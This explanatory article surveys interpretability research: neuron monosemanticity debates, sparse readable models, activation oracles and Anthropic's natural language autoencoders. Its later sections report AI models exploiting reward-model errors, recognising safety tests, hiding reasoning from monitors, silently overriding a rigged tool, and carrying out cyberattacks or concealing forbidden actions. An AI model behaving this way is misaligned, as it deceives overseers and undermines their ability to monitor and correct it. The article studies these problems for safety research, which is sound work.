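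Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training, each related to something it already detects. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call it polysemantic. If superposition is right, the things that share a neuron should often be unrelated, grouped only because they rarely occur together, whereas under Cammarata's hypothesis a chain of similar cases should connect them.

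He also retrained InceptionV1, the image classifier from the Circuits thread, with later improvements in architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but he judged 99–100% of those in the retrained network easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds, but he did not find neurons that mixed unrelated things. This is his best evidence, because superposition should increase as networks get smaller. However, it comes from image models and depends on his own judgement of what is interpretable.

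For language models, the figures look like this:

| Model | Assessment | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 1558M | OpenAI's automated labelling, 2023 | 1.7% of neurons interpretable |
| GPT-2 1558M | Cammarata with newer tools, 2026 | About 70% of 500 random neurons have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | Preliminary audit, 2026 | About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

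A "pole" is one end of a neuron's range. In Qwen and most other recent models, each neuron has two input vectors, *g* and *u*, and its activation is

*a* = SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*)

The second factor can be negative, so the neuron's activation can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others. Counting positive and negative activations separately makes neurons look more specialized. For example, a neuron with positive activations for chess and negative ones for soup would count as two units, each detecting one topic.

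The jump from 1.7% to 90% attracted the most attention, but it compares different models, tools and definitions. The blogger thezvi made this objection in *I Can See Everything*, but still called the essay an important contribution. The 70% result is for the same model as the 1.7%, so comparing those two removes one of the differences. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance cannot explain the increase. A looser definition could explain some of it, since the 2023 project scored automatic labels and the newer figure counts neurons with one main meaning.

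Cammarata concedes that the result depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In the sets he examined more closely, which he calls relatively small, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He says he included an overall figure partly because early readers wanted one, and that it is a rough guide.

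Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He also doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless could matter in combination with others. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

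Nanda's and Hilton's objections could hold even if the 90% figure is right, because a neuron's label does not describe the computation the neuron takes part in, just as knowing what most words in a book mean is different from following its argument. The essay also matters commercially. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in this work.

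### Goodfire's tests

The essay relied largely on examples and estimates. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata is a co-author and the whole team works at Goodfire, so this is not an independent check.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's expert MLPs to zero on each pass, which raised its loss by 2.9%. Most of what the neurons contribute therefore comes from the strongest 7.8% of activations. But a small rise in loss can mean a large drop in ability, as it did when Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with an SAE's reconstructions.

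Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output. For each neuron, they grouped texts that produced similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. This method improves on judging a neuron by the texts that activate it, because texts that look unrelated to a person may lead to the same computation. Some neurons remain polysemantic by this measure. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

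Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested by giving them to another model:

| Task for the model with the description | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Predict strong activations token by token, as a substitute for the neuron's own | Undoes 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, out of the damage that can be undone |
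| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The 95% is the weakest of these results, because passages about Colorado are easy to tell from random ones and a label that was far too broad would also score well. Writing new text is a much harder test, since text based on a wrong description would be unlikely to beat 10 billion tokens of real examples. But passing shows only that the description contains something the neuron responds to, so a neuron with two meanings would pass if the description covered one of them. The substitution test would detect the missing meaning if it mattered often, but Tigges and colleagues ran it on strong activations, where neurons are easiest to describe.

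### Models trained to be readable

Another approach is to train a new model whose parts are easier to interpret. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers did this with weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero. Each neuron connects to few others, so the circuits are small enough to inspect.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) restricted the activations instead. Their five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons per layer but keeps only the eight most active at each token. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons based on texts that activated them, then used the descriptions to pick out new activating texts. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons from an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 50% for guessing. For an ordinary model with as many neurons, the figure was 67%, so the improvement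 comes mainly from sparsity rather than size.

Because the true units of this model are known, it can be used to test other methods. A transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to the closest true neuron directions, compared with 0.47 for an SAE. Transcoders may do better because they have to reproduce the MLP's computation, while an SAE only has to reconstruct the result.

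The model also provides some evidence on superposition. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons. Compression can therefore mix many units in a model of real text, not only in the synthetic data of *Toy Models of Superposition*. The number alone does not refute Cammarata, because 150 narrow neurons could together represent one broad concept. Deciding between the two accounts would require knowing whether the combined neurons are related.

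These models are small, and building a readable model does not explain the ones that companies already use. The extra width that readable models need may be manageable, however. From 35 trained models, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to predict equally well.

### Asking a model about an activation

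A neuron's label summarises its behaviour over many texts, but researchers may want to know what a whole activation contains at a single token. A lens gives a list of single words, and an SAE gives a list of features that someone has to interpret.

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) is a form of activation patching that inserts an activation from one prompt into another, which is designed to make the model describe the activation in words. This works to some extent without any training, because models can partly interpret their own activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned for the task do substantially better.

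Karvonen and colleagues called such fine-tuned models activation oracles in December 2025. An oracle takes an activation and answers a question about it, such as "What language is this text in?". Its training examples come from texts where researchers know the answer, for instance because an instruction told the model what to talk about. The oracle then has to generalise to activations whose contents nobody knows.

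Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%. The oracles also gave confident, made-up answers. One, asked about a response concerning electronic locks, gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. A question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents its user as Russian may answer "yes" based on the question alone, even if the activation contains no such information. The team notes that its simple training method probably made these problems worse.

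### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic removed the need for both questions and known answers. Like an SAE, their natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a text of up to about 500 tokens. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives the activation *h* in place of a token's embedding, inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description. It writes a text *z*.
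2. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one *h* came from, reads *z* and produces an estimate of the activation, *ĥ*.

The model under study does not change. Training minimises the average error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent, as an SAE's decoder does. The verbaliser cannot, because it chooses its words by sampling, and no gradient passes through that choice. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the reward

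*r* = −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Suppose *h* is (0.6, 0.8), and the verbaliser writes two descriptions. From "a rhyme about a rabbit", the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6), for a reward of −0.08. From "a recipe", it produces (1, 0), for a reward of −0.80. The first reward is above the average of −0.44 and the second is below it, so training makes the first description more likely and the second less likely. The same step also adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring both estimates closer to (0.6, 0.8).

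This reward does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the two parts could develop a private code. Early attempts that started from plain copies of the model sometimes ended in garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the texts that produced the activations, and later penalised the verbaliser for text that differed too much from ordinary language. After training on the summaries, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

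The researchers tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order or translating them into French before reconstruction. Each change reduced the explained variance only slightly. These changes would have broken a code that depended on exact wording, so most of the useful information is probably in the text's ordinary meaning.

They also tested whether the descriptions are connected to the model's behavior. Given the line about the man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, Claude Opus 4.6 planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme, as Haiku had. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house", and related words to match. They reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, then added the scaled difference between them to the model's activation. The next line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the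 time. Replacing the activation outright had no such effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked on Haiku at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

### Three cases from Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. One version replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but the NLA descriptions had referred to Russian well before that word, and the reply was still in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English alongside answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples, which strongly supports their explanation because the search could have contradicted it.

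In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. An attribution graph confirmed this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem. The descriptions mentioned deception only where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpret this as the model noticing the mismatch rather than planning to deceive.

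The third case concerns whether models recognise safety tests. In the blackmail scenario, one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model had written nothing similar. The researchers then took 50 random tokens from each of many transcripts and counted a transcript as positive if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports positive rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

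These rates do not measure how often the model believes it is in a test. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts, because any of the 50 descriptions in each could trigger it. Comparing conditions is more informative. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers made prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. On the blackmail test, however, the NLA detected suspicion of a test less often than the model expressed it openly, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer.

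### An auditing test with baselines

For a harder comparison, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in the scoring systems used to train chatbots, this time in a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It had learned from invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 such errors. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the study listed this as something the scoring systems scored more highly. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the reason for the odd behaviour.

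Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12–15% of attempts. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. They had features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the general idea of exploiting the scoring system. NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data, but not agents that could search only the pretraining documents, since those agents quickly found the invented study by searching for "reward model".

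The improvement was large relative to the baseline, but the agent still failed more than five times out of six. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. When NLAs were trained on a later layer, their descriptions mentioned individual habits but never the reason behind them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the earlier rules undervalued it. The change applied to SAEs too, so it does not obviously explain the difference between the methods.

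A more basic doubt is whether the answer came from the activation. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights contained the invented study. Its mention of "known reward model biases" may have come from the activation or from those weights. The answer would be useful to an auditor either way, but this ambiguity makes it harder to interpret as evidence about what one activation contains.

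### Fluent but invented explanations

NLAs often make false statements, and further training did not reduce the rate. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The reconstruction objective probably penalizes such errors only lightly, because a wrong title from the right period may still lead to roughly the right activation. Statements about a text's general theme were correct more often than statements about names or quotations.

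Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two other signs that a statement is true. True statements were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting them tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. These are tendencies across many statements, so they cannot verify a single one. They were also found using statements about the input text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether they hold for statements about what a model "believes".

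This matters most for suspicions about tests. A verbaliser is itself a language model and has learned what AI safety tests look like. If an activation represents only blackmail and an engineer, the verbaliser could add, as a plausible detail, that the scene seems contrived. A linear probe has much less capacity to invent such a detail. The low rates on ordinary conversations and the steering results make it unlikely that invention alone explains the overall pattern, but any single description could still be wrong. The researchers therefore recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them.

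Describing activations in sentences is also impractical for constant monitoring, because describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens of output. The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix per layer, but it gives words rather than sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens in October by discarding noisy groups of activations.

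### Anthropic changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-standing main goal of breaking models down into understandable parts and explaining how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has focused on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now works on monitoring models for misalignment they do not put into words, tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, and the basic science of how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which it explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

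One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less useful for spotting problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the work happens only in the activations, people have to examine the activations directly. Another reason is that there have been incidents in which AI systems carried out cyberattacks on real targets or tried to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, and a transcript may not show this. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect the alignment of future models.

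None of these reasons implies that a full account of a model is impossible, and Cammarata still recommends aiming for one. He thinks mapping a whole network may even be easier than finding a vague concept such as deception inside it, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing.
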